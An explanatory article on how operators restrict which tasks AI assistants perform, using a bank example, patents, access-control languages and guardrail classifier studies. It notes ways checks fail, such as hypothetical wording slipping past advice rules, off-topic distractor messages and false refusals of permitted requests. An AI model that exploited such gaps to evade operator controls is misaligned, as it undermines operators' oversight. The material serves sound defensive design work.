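# Task control policies for AI assistants: how requests are checked by task type and context

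## What a task control policy is and how a request is checked

A task control policy is a set of rules about which kinds of task an AI assistant may carry out, for whom and in what circumstances. Companies write these rules because the software behind their assistants can do far more than the product is meant to do. A large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate new text, can draft a contract, explain a tax rule or write a poem. An airline that uses one to answer questions about baggage has probably not decided to offer those other services, and it may have legal or commercial reasons to prevent the assistant from providing them.

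An *assistant* is the whole product, a language model that answers requests and may also use other software to act on them. The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the assistant and sets its policy. An operator's simplest means of control is the *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. Cisco's design guidance, *AI security reference architectures*, lists the system prompt as a way to limit a chatbot's purpose and adds input checks, output filters, access control and logging. These additions matter because the model may not always follow the system prompt. A *policy checker* compares a request, an action or an answer with the policy. It may be ordinary code, a classifier (a model that sorts text into fixed categories) or a language model. The *enforcement point* is the place in the system where the checker's decision takes effect.

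### A bank's assistant

Cisco uses the example of a retail bank in its announcement of Policy Studio, a tool for writing such rules. The bank's assistant should be able to explain how a 401(k) (a retirement savings account offered by American employers) works. It may have to decline when a customer asks "should I move my savings into index funds", because an answer could count as personalised investment advice under the rules of the SEC, the federal securities regulator, and FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

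Both questions are about investing, so a filter that checked only the topic would block both or allow both. They differ in *task type*, the category of work requested, which is an explanation in one case and a recommendation in the other.

Suppose the same assistant can also look up balances and prepare payments. It does each through a *tool call*, an instruction the model outputs for other software to carry out, in this case the bank's account and payment systems. Task type alone is no longer enough to decide what the assistant may do. The bank also needs the *context*, meaning the facts about a request that affect whether it is allowed: who is asking, about which data, for what purpose, and at what point in the conversation.

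| Request | Task type | Context that matters | Bank's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a 401(k) work? | Explaining a product | None | Permitted |
| Should I move my savings into index funds? | Recommending an investment | The person asking is a customer | Forbidden |
| What is my balance? | Showing account data | The person asking holds the account | Permitted |
| What is my brother's balance? | Showing account data | Someone else holds the account | Forbidden |
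| Send $40 to my landlord | Preparing a transfer | Small sum, payee on file | Permitted |
| Send $40 to this new account number | Preparing a transfer | Payee not on file | Forbidden |

An *out-of-scope request* is a request for a task that the policy does not permit, whether or not the task would harm anyone. The index-fund question is out of scope, and so is a request for a sonnet if the bank has decided that its assistant doesn't write them.

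### How task control differs from content safety and data control

Content safety deals with harm, such as instructions for a weapon or abuse aimed at a person. Most operators worry about similar harms, so a vendor can define them once for everybody. Cisco separates these shared risks from rules specific to one customer, and argues that no general list could cover all such rules. The index-fund question is harmless, so a safety classifier has nothing to detect in it. The two kinds of check can also disagree when a task is permitted but the request is harmful. Explaining how transfers work is a permitted task at the bank, but a customer might want the explanation in order to launder money.

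Data control governs which information the system may use. The essay *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) argues that the operator's software should settle this before it builds the prompt, the text sent to the model. The software first determines what the user is allowed to see and retrieves only that. It then builds the prompt from the user's intent and the authorised data, so the model never has to decide what it may reveal. According to the essay, models are good at summarising and explaining what they receive but bad at enforcing access, because they produce plausible language without understanding what it means for a permission to lapse.

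This argument is hard to fault for the balance request. If the bank's software fetches only the account of the person who has logged in, the model never receives the brother's balance and can't reveal it, however the request is worded. The argument doesn't apply to the index-fund question, because the model can recommend a fund from general knowledge. Withholding the customer's data would not prevent the forbidden task. The bank also can't decide whether to allow the request before the customer writes it, since only the wording shows whether they want an explanation or a recommendation. Some component has to interpret that wording, and it will sometimes make mistakes.

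### Cisco's two patent applications

Cisco's patent application *Task Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence Based on Prompt Processing Units*, filed on 30 October 2024, uses the term "task control policy" and covers most of the sequence of checks. Its main claim (a claim is a numbered statement of what the applicant wants exclusive rights to) describes a device that identifies the task type and context a prompt indicates, and authorises the prompt on that basis. After the model responds, the device determines whether the user may have the response, based on the response itself, the task type and the context, and withholds it if not.

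In other claims, the device compares the task type and context with a task control policy. When they violate it, the device may block the prompt or have it "reengineered", meaning rewritten before it reaches the model. The device logs the violation and uses the logs to generate descriptions of violations across many prompts. One claim lets the context include a file from a retrieval-augmented generation system, software that looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. The context can therefore cover what the model is about to read as well as who is asking.

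*Data Controls Using Prompt Processing Units*, a related application filed a day later and published in June 2025, describes the mechanism in more detail. Yannuzzi and colleagues object that companies send prompts to outside models without any means of their own to understand what those prompts ask for. They argue that masking names and numbers is a poor remedy because the model often needs the sensitive information to do the job. Pattern matching works poorly on natural language, where a user can refer to protected data without typing any of it.

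On 6 January 2026, an examiner at the US patent office rejected all twenty claims of the task control application as obvious, based on two earlier applications. Fan's application describes an assistant that selects software to carry out a spoken request such as "book me a flight to Seattle". Channapattan's describes a natural-language interface that screens queries for malicious or forbidden wording and can remove that wording or reject the query. The rejection is non-final, so Cisco may amend the claims or argue against it. As of 19 April 2026, the last recorded step was a 30 March request for an interview with the examiner.

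Under American patent law, a new invention can still be rejected if its differences from earlier work would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The rejection therefore has no bearing on whether the design would work, but it does rest on a broad reading of the claims. In the passages the examiner cites from Fan, the user gives permission for a booking, whereas under a task control policy the operator gives permission and may refuse the user who is asking. For the check on the response, the examiner relies on a paragraph of Channapattan about screening the user's incoming query.

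Both Cisco applications describe designs. Yannuzzi and colleagues promise "higher accuracy" but report no test of it, and the Cisco claims define what the device does but give no measure of how often it does so correctly. The applications are useful here because they show where the checks would go.

### A request on its way through the checks

For example, a customer might log in to the bank's app, write that they are 52 and have $80,000 in savings, and ask whether to move it into index funds.

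The request first reaches a gateway, software through which all traffic to the model passes. Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt*, a white paper that follows a prompt through a data centre, assigns policy and routing decisions to gateways and routers, separately from the processors that parse the text and run the model. An operator that stops a request at the gateway therefore avoids running the model to answer it. In the design by Yannuzzi and colleagues, a plug-in on the gateway diverts the prompt to the checking system, along with identifiers for the user, the tenant (the client organisation whose traffic this is) and the application. The gateway can recognise the application from the key that the application uses to connect.

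**Task recognition.** The prompt then enters the *prompt processing unit*, which identifies the tasks the user requests, the sensitive data those tasks need, any constraints on doing them, and the output the user expects. For the bank's customer, the task is recommending an investment, the data is the savings balance, and the expected output is a yes or no with reasons. The unit attaches these features to the prompt as metadata without changing the text, so several checkers can use them at once. Yannuzzi and colleagues also allow for specialised units in fields such as healthcare and finance, where the same words may refer to different tasks.

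The identifiers from the gateway supply part of the context. In one variant, they go straight to the checker without passing through the prompt processing unit. Keeping them separate from the text is useful because anyone can type "I am a licensed adviser at this bank" into a chat window, whereas a user ID comes from a login and the user can't change it by typing something different.

To decide on a request, the policy checker uses the identifiers to find the rules that apply in a policy matrix, a table that an administrator has filled in. It then compares the features of the prompt with those rules. Yannuzzi and colleagues do this by similarity search, which looks for the closest match where an exact one may not exist. They expect the search to be manageable because the administrator writes the rules in a limited vocabulary. Customers can use any wording, and it is unclear from the applications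 how well the unit would translate it into the administrator's terms.

In the worked example, someone in a sales department sends a request that includes sentiment analysis, which means estimating mood or attitude from text. Company policy prohibits this, so the checker flags the request. The company might object because it finds sentiment analysis unreliable, which is a rule about a task, or because the person being analyzed never agreed to it, which is a rule about data. A single prohibition can therefore be both a task control and a data control.

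The checker returns a pass, a flag or a block, and the operator decides whether the checker or the gateway enforces that result. If the gateway does, the checker only reports, and the gateway blocks the prompt or has it rewritten. A flag doesn't stop a prompt by itself. If the bank's compliance team believes that flagged prompts never reach the model, but the gateway only records them and sends them on, the bank's rule has no effect. The bank could block the index-fund question outright, or have it rewritten as a request to explain how index funds differ from savings accounts, which the assistant may answer.

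A prompt that passes goes to the model, which may make tool calls before it answers. Cisco's twenty claims describe checks on the prompt and the response, but none mentions a check on these tool calls. That omission is tolerable for an assistant that only writes replies. When a customer asks the bank's assistant to send $40 to the landlord, however, the payment system may have prepared the transfer before any check of the answer begins, and withholding the answer would not undo it. Cisco has since released Agentic IAM (identity and access management for software agents), which is aimed at this part of the process. According to the analyst firm Info-Tech Research Group, it gives an agent short-lived permissions for a single task. Such a permission is a *task-scoped permission*, which the system grants for one task and withdraws when the task ends.

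The response needs its own check because a permitted question can draw a forbidden answer. A customer may ask how index funds work, and the request passes every check because it only asks for an explanation. The model then adds to its explanation that "index funds have outperformed active management since 2000". In Cisco's bank example, a draft rule against recommendations lets this kind of comparison through even though it steers the reader towards a particular investment. In Cisco's claims, an intermediate layer holds the response until the checker has decided, so the customer waits for both the answer and the check.

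**Log.** Finally, the system records the violation. A single entry is of little use to the bank, but a month of entries may be useful. If hundreds of customers ask about index funds, the bank might add a referral to a human adviser. If one customer asks for the same transfer in twelve different wordings, someone should probably look at the account. The checker can only record the violations it recognises, so to find the others, the operator has to keep the prompts and answers that passed and have someone review a sample of them.

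### Missed violations and false refusals

A check on a request can go wrong in two ways. A *missed violation* is a forbidden request that the check lets through. Cisco gives a likely example for the bank, in which a customer asks for advice as a hypothetical, beginning "if you were investing in bonds today…" The draft rule in the example doesn't cover hypotheticals, although compliance guidance typically treats hypothetical advice as advice. A *false refusal* is a permitted request that the check stops. A customer who asks "should I expect a penalty if I take money out of my 401(k) early?" wants an explanation of the rules, but a checker that has learned to associate "should I" with advice may block the question.

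The bank answers to its regulator for advice that it wrongly let through, while a false refusal mostly affects the customer, who has to telephone the branch. An operator that hears only from its lawyers will tend to notice the wrongly allowed advice and tighten the rules, which usually produces more false refusals.

Better rules won't prevent every error either, because the checker applies them to whatever the recognition step reports. If the prompt processing unit labels the index-fund question as a request for an explanation, the checker will correctly permit an explanation. Recognition errors can also affect the data controls application. To save computation, Yannuzzi and colleagues let the system bypass the data controls whenever the unit finds that a prompt needs no data, and they expect no loss of reliability. That holds only if the unit is right. If it overlooks data that a task needs,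 the prompt goes to the model without being checked against the data policy.

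## How the rules are written

A policy checker needs rules that give an answer for every request. An operator can get them by writing the policy as a function, which takes four facts about a request and returns an effect:

*effect = policy(user role, task type, data, circumstances)*

The effect is usually permit or deny. Databricks' *Custom guardrail examples*, documentation for a data and AI platform, adds a third effect, ASK, which pauses a tool call until a person approves it. Each rule covers some combinations of the four inputs. The bank might start with five rules:

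| Rule | User role | Task type | Data | Circumstances | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Explaining a product | Public information | Any | Permit |
| 2 | Customer | Showing account data | An account the customer holds | Any | Permit |
| 3 | Customer | Preparing a transfer | An account the customer holds | Payee on file, under $500 | Permit |
| 4 | Customer | Recommending an investment | Any | Any | Deny |
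| 5 | Anyone | Preparing a transfer | Any | Account locked after a fraud report | Deny |

"How does a 401(k) work?" matches rule 1 and nothing else, so the bank permits it.

A customer who asks "What is my brother's balance?" is requesting account data, but rule 2 covers only accounts that the customer holds. No rule matches, so the function returns no result until the bank chooses a default.

Suppose a customer asks to send $40 to their landlord an hour after reporting their phone stolen. Rule 3 permits the transfer, because the landlord is on file and the sum is small. Rule 5 denies it, because the bank locked the account after the report. The bank has to decide which rule takes precedence.

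### When no rule matches, or two do

A *default-deny* policy refuses any request that no rule permits. In one example from Databricks, a function denies any request that lacks a tag naming an eligible project. A *default-allow* policy permits any request that no rule forbids. Another Databricks function works this way, checking for certain forbidden phrases and allowing everything else.

Default-deny suits balances and payments, and the bank can apply it to tool calls fairly easily because it knows which tools it has connected. It is harder to apply to conversation, since a strict version would refuse "Good morning" and "where is your nearest branch?" because neither matches any of the five rules. Default-deny refuses every harmless task that the bank forgets to list, while default-allow permits every task that it forgets to forbid. A reasonable compromise would be to deny unlisted tool calls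 and answer unlisted questions with a fixed message about what the assistant can do.

The same choice arises when the recognition step returns a task type that no rule mentions. XACML, a standard language for access policies first published in 2003, returns "NotApplicable" when no rule covers the request and "Indeterminate" when a rule covers it but the software can't evaluate the rule's condition. *Comparison of ABAC Standards for Data Services*, from the American standards agency NIST, explains both results. (ABAC is attribute-based access control, in which rules test facts about the user, the data and the situation.) The bank would probably refuse the request in both cases, but it should log them separately so that staff can tell a missing rule, which someone may need to write, from a fault in the system.

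For conflicts between rules, XACML lets the author choose a method, and the choice decides what happens to the landlord's $40:

- **Deny-overrides** refuses the transfer, because one rule denies it.
- **Permit-overrides** allows it, because one rule permits it.
- **First-applicable** also allows it, but only because rule 3 comes before rule 5 in the list.
- **Only-one-applicable** returns Indeterminate, because two rules apply.

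In practice, a prohibition usually overrides a permission when the two conflict. In NIST's tax example, agents may edit tax returns between 8 am and 6 pm, but never their own. The prohibition would be pointless if the general permission could override it. Some permissions do override prohibitions. In NIST's hospital example, a doctor normally may not open records from another ward, but may do so if the patient is in critical condition.

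The hospital example also shows how easy it is to leave a default unstated. Two of the policy's three rules deny access, and the third permits it for critical patients. NIST lists an intern reading a record in the intern's own ward as authorised, but none of the rules permits this. Under NIST's definition of permit-overrides, a request that no rule permits is denied, so the list only makes sense under default-allow.

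Cedar, a newer policy language, does not leave this choice to the policy's author. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the software allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. This combines default-deny with deny-overrides, so Cedar refuses both the brother's balance and the landlord's transfer. The order of the rules makes no difference.

Rule 4 ensures that the bank still refuses investment recommendations if a colleague later adds a broad rule such as "premium customers may ask for anything about investments". If no rule permitted these recommendations, the bank would refuse them under Cedar's method even without rule 4. *Cedar* (2024) compares forbid rules to guardrails because they continue to apply whatever permissions people add.

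A policy system also needs a default for when a rule produces an error. Cedar ignores the rule, whereas Databricks denies the request. If the fraud status were missing from the landlord request, rule 5 would fail. Cedar would then ignore rule 5 and permit the transfer under rule 3. Databricks would block it, along with every legitimate transfer until someone restored the missing data.

### Roles, attributes and tasks before language models

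Most of this structure is older than language models. In role-based access control, administrators attach permissions to roles and assign users to those roles, so a new bank teller gets a teller's permissions on the first day without anyone having to list them again. *Role-Based Access Control* (Sandhu, 1997) traces this approach back to the first multi-user computers.

Rule 2 can be written with attribute-based access control but not with roles, because customers all have the same role and each is allowed to see a different account. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) defines attribute-based access control as deciding whether to allow an operation by evaluating attributes of the user, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions. One of NIST's formulas lets a doctor read or write a patient's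 record if both are in the same ward. Rule 2 compares the customer with the account holder in the same way.

The task itself came in with Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*. They objected that a conventional permission can be used any number of times, whatever work is in progress, and often stays switched on long after the work is over. Conventional systems treat permissions as a set of triples, each with a subject, an object and an action:

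*P ⊆ S × O × A*

Thomas and Sandhu added two more elements, a usage and validity count *U* and an authorisation step *AS*:

*P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS*

An authorisation step is the software equivalent of signing a form. When a sales clerk signs an order, the step becomes valid and switches on the permissions needed for that order. Each use of a permission counts toward a limit, and the permission switches off at that limit. A supervisor can also put the step on hold without cancelling it. At the bank, approving the landlord's $40 would allow one payment and leave no standing permission. Thomas and Sandhu described a model and left its implementation for later, but later systems that generate permissions for a single task use the same idea.

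When a workflow system starts each task, the software can always identify which task is in progress. But an assistant has to work out the task from the wording of a customer's message, so how the operator divides tasks into categories affects how many mistakes the assistant makes.

### How fine the task categories should be

With a single category for investments, the bank would have to permit or forbid explanations and recommendations together. Splitting the category in two avoids this, but the recognition step then has to tell the two apart, and a comparison of past returns could fit either. If the bank made comparisons a third category, the recognition step would have to distinguish them from both explanations and recommendations, which would create more room for error.

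Finer categories also make more work for whoever writes the rules. With three roles, ten task types, four classes of data and five sets of circumstances, there are 600 combinations. With forty task types, there are 2,400. A rule can cover many combinations, but someone still has to consider whether it gives the right answer for each.

It makes sense to split a category only where the policy treats the two parts differently. The bank permits explanations of both retirement accounts and savings accounts, so confusing the two does no harm and they can share a category. The policy does treat explanations and recommendations differently, so the bank needs a written test to tell them apart, such as whether the answer suggests what this particular customer should do.

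### Three forms a policy can take

*Data Controls Using Prompt Processing Units* uses a lookup table called a **policy matrix**, with rows indexed by user, tenant and client application. The cells in each row list the purposes the user may pursue, the sensitive data they may use, where the output may go, and which document collections and models may be involved. Another cell covers location, including where the user is relative to the model.

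An auditor can find out what one salesperson may do by reading that salesperson's row, without any programming. Similarly, NIST says of access control in general that software can efficiently review what a given user may do when the policy is a list of relations, but not when it consists of logical formulas.

A matrix is less suited to conditions that depend on the details of a request. The bank could write "payees on file" in a cell, but code would still have to look up the payee. The matrix in the application also has no separate cell for task type. Its ban on sentiment analysis comes under data minimisation, so an operator that wanted to control tasks would do better to add a task column. A bank with a million customers would want a row for each role rather than each customer, since nobody could maintain a million rows by hand.

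**Executable rules** are policies written as code. Databricks' keyword policy is a short function in SQL, a database language. It converts the message to lower case and searches for "lawsuit", "legal advice" and "investment advice". It denies the request if it finds any of these terms and allows it otherwise.

The function always gives the same answer to the same message, and an engineer can predict that answer, but some of its answers would be wrong for the bank. The function allows "Should I move my savings into index funds?" because the question contains none of the three phrases. It also blocks "Is this investment advice?", which is a reasonable question from a cautious customer. Databricks recommends a language model for topics where a keyword list is too imprecise.

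Code works much better for rule 3, because the checker receives the payee and the sum as values it can compare. Code can also enforce rule 4 if another component has already labelled the request as a recommendation, although the labelling then requires the difficult judgement.

The people who best understand a rule often can't read the code it is written in. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) notes that analysts, auditors and managers usually know what the access rules should be, but writing them takes expertise in specialised languages. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) uses Rego, the language of the widely adopted Open Policy Agent, partly because non-technical reviewers can follow it.

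Language models can also translate the rules from ordinary prose. The Prose2Policy software picks out the statements that express access rules, breaks each into parts such as subject, action and resource, and checks these against the organisation's own list of terms. It then produces Rego code that denies access by default, and tests for that code. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) limits the model to filling in a fixed template, from which an ordinary compiler builds the policy.

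Automatic checks are run on the compiler's output, including one that no rule both allows and denies the same access. These checks cover only how the policy is built, so a policy could pass them all even if the model wrote "over $500" where the bank's document had "under $500". The paper's main measure is therefore faithfulness, meaning whether each rule matches the sentence it came from.

Rules written as code allow one kind of audit that the other forms don't. *How We Built Cedar* describes a tool that translates Cedar policies into logical formulas for a solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a formula. An auditor could use it to check whether the policies would allow any possible request to move money out of a locked account, rather than testing a sample of requests.

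**Natural-language rules** go to a language model, which uses them to judge each request or answer. In Databricks' example for a financial assistant, the model should flag answers that give "individualized investment, tax, or legal advice" or a specific recommendation to a person, but not general education. This is close to the distinction the bank needs, and no list of keywords could express it.

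Databricks advises describing both what the model should flag and what it should allow, because a model given only a list of forbidden content tends to flag too much. It also suggests including a tie-breaker for borderline cases and running a trial period in which the system records decisions without blocking anything.

A compliance officer can read such a rule and object to its wording, but can't tell from the text alone how the model will apply it. Databricks warns that the same input can occasionally get different verdicts, so an auditor has to review a sample of decisions as well as the text.

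The bank will probably need more than one form of rule. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* argues against letting a model enforce access, and that objection holds for rules 2, 3 and 5, because the system can check them against the bank's own records once it knows the task. Rule 4 depends on what an answer means, so a written rule that a model reads is a better fit.

### Turning design documents into checks

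Many companies already have rules scattered through their design documents. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) built a system that collects these rules and turns them into prompts for a policy checker. They tried it on two internal applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre, the team that responds to security alerts.

1. **Documents to policy tree.** A language model reads product requirements, technical designs and prompts taken from the application's source code. It picks out sentences that set a security rule or limit the use of data, and sorts them into four groups: permitted inputs, forbidden inputs, permitted outputs and forbidden outputs. A second AI agent checks each rule and its group. The system then attaches examples from the documents, which completes the policy tree.
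2. **Tree to written rules.** The system turns the tree into a readable document in which each rule has examples of compliance and violation.
3. **Rules to checkers.** It inserts the document into two prompts, one for checking inputs and one for checking outputs. Each prompt casts a model as a compliance analyst, which must return a verdict and a short reason in a fixed format. Ordinary software then allows the message, blocks it or raises an alert.
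4. **Human review.** Security engineers approve the prompts, edit them, or reject them and have the system start again from corrected documents.

The HR checker allows "Update my address on Workday" but blocks "My address is 21 Victoria St", because the second message contains personal data. An employee could therefore ask for the change and then be unable to supply the new address. Each rule is defensible on its own, but somebody needs to test them together on a whole task.

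Kholkar and Ahuja tested the first step by comparing the extracted rules with a set written by security engineers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' rules for the HR application and 19.4% for the security application. None of the other three models found more than 18% in either. Sorting was also poor, and o1 scored zero in both applications on the group for forbidden inputs, which contains the rules about what the assistant should refuse. Current models are well ahead of these and may do better, but no model can extract rules that engineers know but haven't written down.

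The engineers asked for changes to both policies, and Kholkar and Ahuja report that the changes were minimal. That is hard to reconcile with an extraction step that missed four-fifths of the security rules. The missing rules may have mattered little, or the engineers may not have noticed they were missing, since omissions are harder to spot than errors in the text.

Kholkar and Ahuja tested the checkers on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application, including deliberate attacks. The table gives the share each model classified correctly.

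| Model | HR inputs | HR outputs | Security inputs | Security outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemma-1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

Random guessing would score about 50%, so Gemma, the smallest model, did worse than chance. With only 100 examples, the 73% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and GPT-4o's lead over the much smaller Qwen on HR inputs could be luck. Kholkar and Ahuja also put more effort into tuning the prompts for GPT models.

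They consider this accuracy useful for a first filter that sends doubtful cases to a person. That depends on how often the filter misses violations and how often it refuses acceptable requests, and they report only overall accuracy. They also describe the system as default-deny, but the model must label every message in-domain or out-of-domain, with no third option for requests the rules don't cover. The system refuses such a request only if the model puts it in the forbidden category.

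### Finding rules nobody has written

Policy-as-prompt can only find rules that are already in the documents. Cisco's Policy Studio, the authoring tool that the bank example comes from, is for operators who haven't yet worked out what their rules should be. The description below is Cisco's own, and Cisco gives no measurements of how well the tool works.

The policy owner, such as a compliance officer, works with an AI agent that drafts the policy. The agent asks questions, which Cisco calls insights, and the owner can agree with, disagree with or dismiss each one. Some questions come from gaps in the draft, such as a missing rule on hypothetical advice. The owner can answer these without reading any customer chats.

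Other questions come from running the draft on the bank's real conversations. The agent groups the draft's decisions by the reasoning behind them and shows the owner examples from each group. In Cisco's illustration, one group holds 31 comparisons of past returns that the draft wrongly let through. The owner gives one answer for the whole group, and the agent rewrites the policy to match. Cisco says that a policy with ten distinct judgements takes about ten answers, whether the bank supplies seventy chats or seventy thousand.

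Cisco contrasts this with tools that search automatically for a prompt that reproduces a set of human labels. Those tools work when people already agree on the rule. A compliance officer who is still deciding what separates education from advice may label Monday's chats differently from Friday's, and a prompt fitted to those labels will reproduce the inconsistency. This seems right, and is a good reason to settle the general rule before labelling hundreds of examples.

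The finished policy defines the forbidden conduct, marks the boundary between it and permitted conduct, and includes worked examples of close cases. Compliance staff and auditors read the same text that the model applies to each request. Cisco modelled the policy on its own policies for shared safety risks. Those run to more than 300 lines per technique, and Cisco describes them as precise enough for several leading models to reach the same decision on the same input. Agreement between models is useful, but they could all interpret the policy in a way that the bank's lawyers would reject.

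The grouping has a similar weakness. If the agent wrongly treats a certain kind of advice as ordinary education, those chats may end up in a large group of apparently correct decisions, which the owner has little reason to open. As with the logs, the bank would need someone to review a random sample, preferably someone who took no part in the session.

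## Recognising which task a prompt asks for

Rule 4 of the bank's policy forbids recommending an investment. To apply it, the bank's software has to recognise a request for a recommendation however the customer words it. Methods range from a list of forbidden phrases to a language model that reads the whole policy. The more elaborate methods recognise more wordings but cost more per request.

### Keywords and embeddings

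A keyword rule returns a match or no match and takes almost no compute. Like the Databricks keyword function, it can miss forbidden requests and block permitted ones. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) gives an example from a technology company that forbids access to session cookies and session temporary files. An employee asks to store some working files temporarily and have them deleted after two days. The policy permits this, but a rule that looked for "temporary" and "files" would block it.

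Comparing *embeddings* depends less on exact words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Software often compares two embeddings by cosine similarity:

*similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)*

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. A result near 1 means the lists are nearly proportional. The bank could embed a few example requests for each task type in advance, then give every new request the task type of its nearest example. Classifying a request takes one pass through a small model, and adding a task type requires only a few more examples.

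Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, tested embeddings on the simpler question of whether a request is off-topic for the assistant's system prompt, such as a request for Python code sent to a healthcare policy assistant. They embedded the system prompt and the request, and flagged the request if the similarity was too low. Of the flagged requests, 97% really were off-topic (a *precision* of 0.97), but the method caught only 42% of all off-topic requests (a *recall* of 0.42). Comparing each request with six stored examples instead raised recall to 0.63.

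A stricter cut-off would have caught more off-topic requests but also wrongly refused more on-topic ones. The similarity score correctly ranked 89% of random pairs of one off-topic and one on-topic request, so it carried more information than the chosen cut-off used.

The bank's problem is harder than this one. A request for an explanation and a request for a recommendation can share a subject, so their embeddings are likely to be close.

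### Classifiers trained on a fixed list of tasks

A classifier can learn that difference from labelled examples of both tasks. It takes a request, computes a score *z* for each of the *K* task types on its list, and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p(task i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))*

The classifier can be small and fast. Collecting the examples takes the most effort, and the bank has to do it again whenever the policy changes. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) points out that fine-tuned classifiers need new data and retraining for a new policy.

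Describing a new category in words doesn't solve this problem. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) added a category called "Policy Violations" to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta with its own list of harms, and explained that it covered any breach of the operator's rules. On their test of custom rules, the classifier scored 13.1% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

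A language model can write the missing examples. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) starts from a written rule and a few unlabelled conversations. A model lists how cases under the rule can vary, then writes cases close to the boundary, each with an intended label. Another copy of the model presents arguments for that label to a panel of model judges. If the judges don't all agree, the system rewrites the case using their objections, and discards it if it keeps failing. A small model then trains on the remaining cases.

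Mazza and Levi tested this on four rules. The table shows accuracy on 112 to 200 human-curated test cases per rule.

| Checker | Repeated messages | Employee locations | Plan instructions | Health compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, given the rule | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained on the rule | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini, given the rule | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |
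| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, given the rule | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |

Training made a large difference to the small model. Its lead over GPT-5-mini is less impressive, since the two are within two points of each other on three of the four rules, a gap that could easily be chance in tests of this size. Mazza and Levi, who work for the company Plurai, present the method as a way to avoid paying for a larger model on every request. The results support that claim better than they support a gain in accuracy. The bank would still need to train a checker for each rule and keep them all maintained.

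### Classifiers that read the system prompt with the request

A classifier can handle new tasks without retraining if it learns to judge whether a request fits a system prompt, instead of learning a list of tasks. Chua and colleagues at Singapore's Government Technology Agency built a detector that takes a system prompt and a request and returns the probability that the request is off-topic. An operator with a new assistant only has to supply its system prompt.

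The researchers had no real conversations to train the detector on, because an operator needs it before the assistant has any users. So they described the problem to GPT-4o and had it write more than two million examples, each pairing a system prompt with a request, half on-topic and half off-topic. To vary the results, they changed the domain, style and length, and inserted random seed words. They also asked for edge cases such as very short prompts and requests in several languages.

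They trained two designs on this data. A *bi-encoder* runs the system prompt and the request through an embedding model separately, then combines the results in a few added layers that predict whether the two texts match. A *cross-encoder* processes both texts together, so it can compare individual words from the start. The bi-encoder used a model with 33 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. The table compares both designs with OpenAI's general-purpose models on 17,201 pairs held back from training.

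| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the request | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, told in its instructions to refuse off-topic requests | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Each check took about 0.03 seconds on a single older graphics card.

These scores come from tests on text written by GPT-4o, which also wrote the detectors' training data. On requests from other sources, the cross-encoder lost its near-perfect score and did worse than the bi-encoder. Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from existing safety tests with random system prompts, which made nearly all of the requests off-topic as well as harmful. The bi-encoder caught 99% of the requests from HarmBench and 97% of those from TrustLLM, while the cross-encoder caught 83% and 78%.

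Chua and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may differ from real use. They also note that "off-topic" means little when a system prompt allows almost anything, that they worked mainly in English, and that multi-turn conversations and non-text inputs need further work. The bank has an additional problem because the index-fund question is on-topic for its assistant, so there is no obvious reason why a detector trained to identify irrelevance would flag it.

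*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the chip company NVIDIA, dealt with longer conversations. The researchers had language models write 540 scenarios in nine domains, such as booking a dental appointment, with detailed instructions for each. The models then wrote two conversations per scenario, 1,080 in all, and added to each about five *distractors*, which are user messages meant to lead the assistant off its task. In a conversation about booking a flight, one distractor was "How do I get my pilot's license?"

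Sreedhar and colleagues trained models to decline the distractors and answer everything else, then tested them in banking, a domain left out of training. They used one set of distractors written by models and another of 100 written by two human experts. A 43-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's conversations declined 99% of GPT-4's distractors but only 75% of the human ones. GPT-4 Turbo, without this training, declined 74% of GPT-4's distractors and 53% of the human ones. An 8-billion-parameter model had the best balance on the human set, declining 81% of the distractors and rarely declining anything it should have answered.

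Human distractors were harder because they stayed closer to the subject. About two-thirds of the synthetic distractors left the permitted topics entirely, compared with a third of the human ones. After an assistant confirms a flight to Miami, for example, a request for a good book is easy to spot, but a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like part of the same conversation even though it is outside the task of booking flights. The bank's problem is much closer to the beach question than to a request for Python code, so the scores on human distractors deserve more weight.

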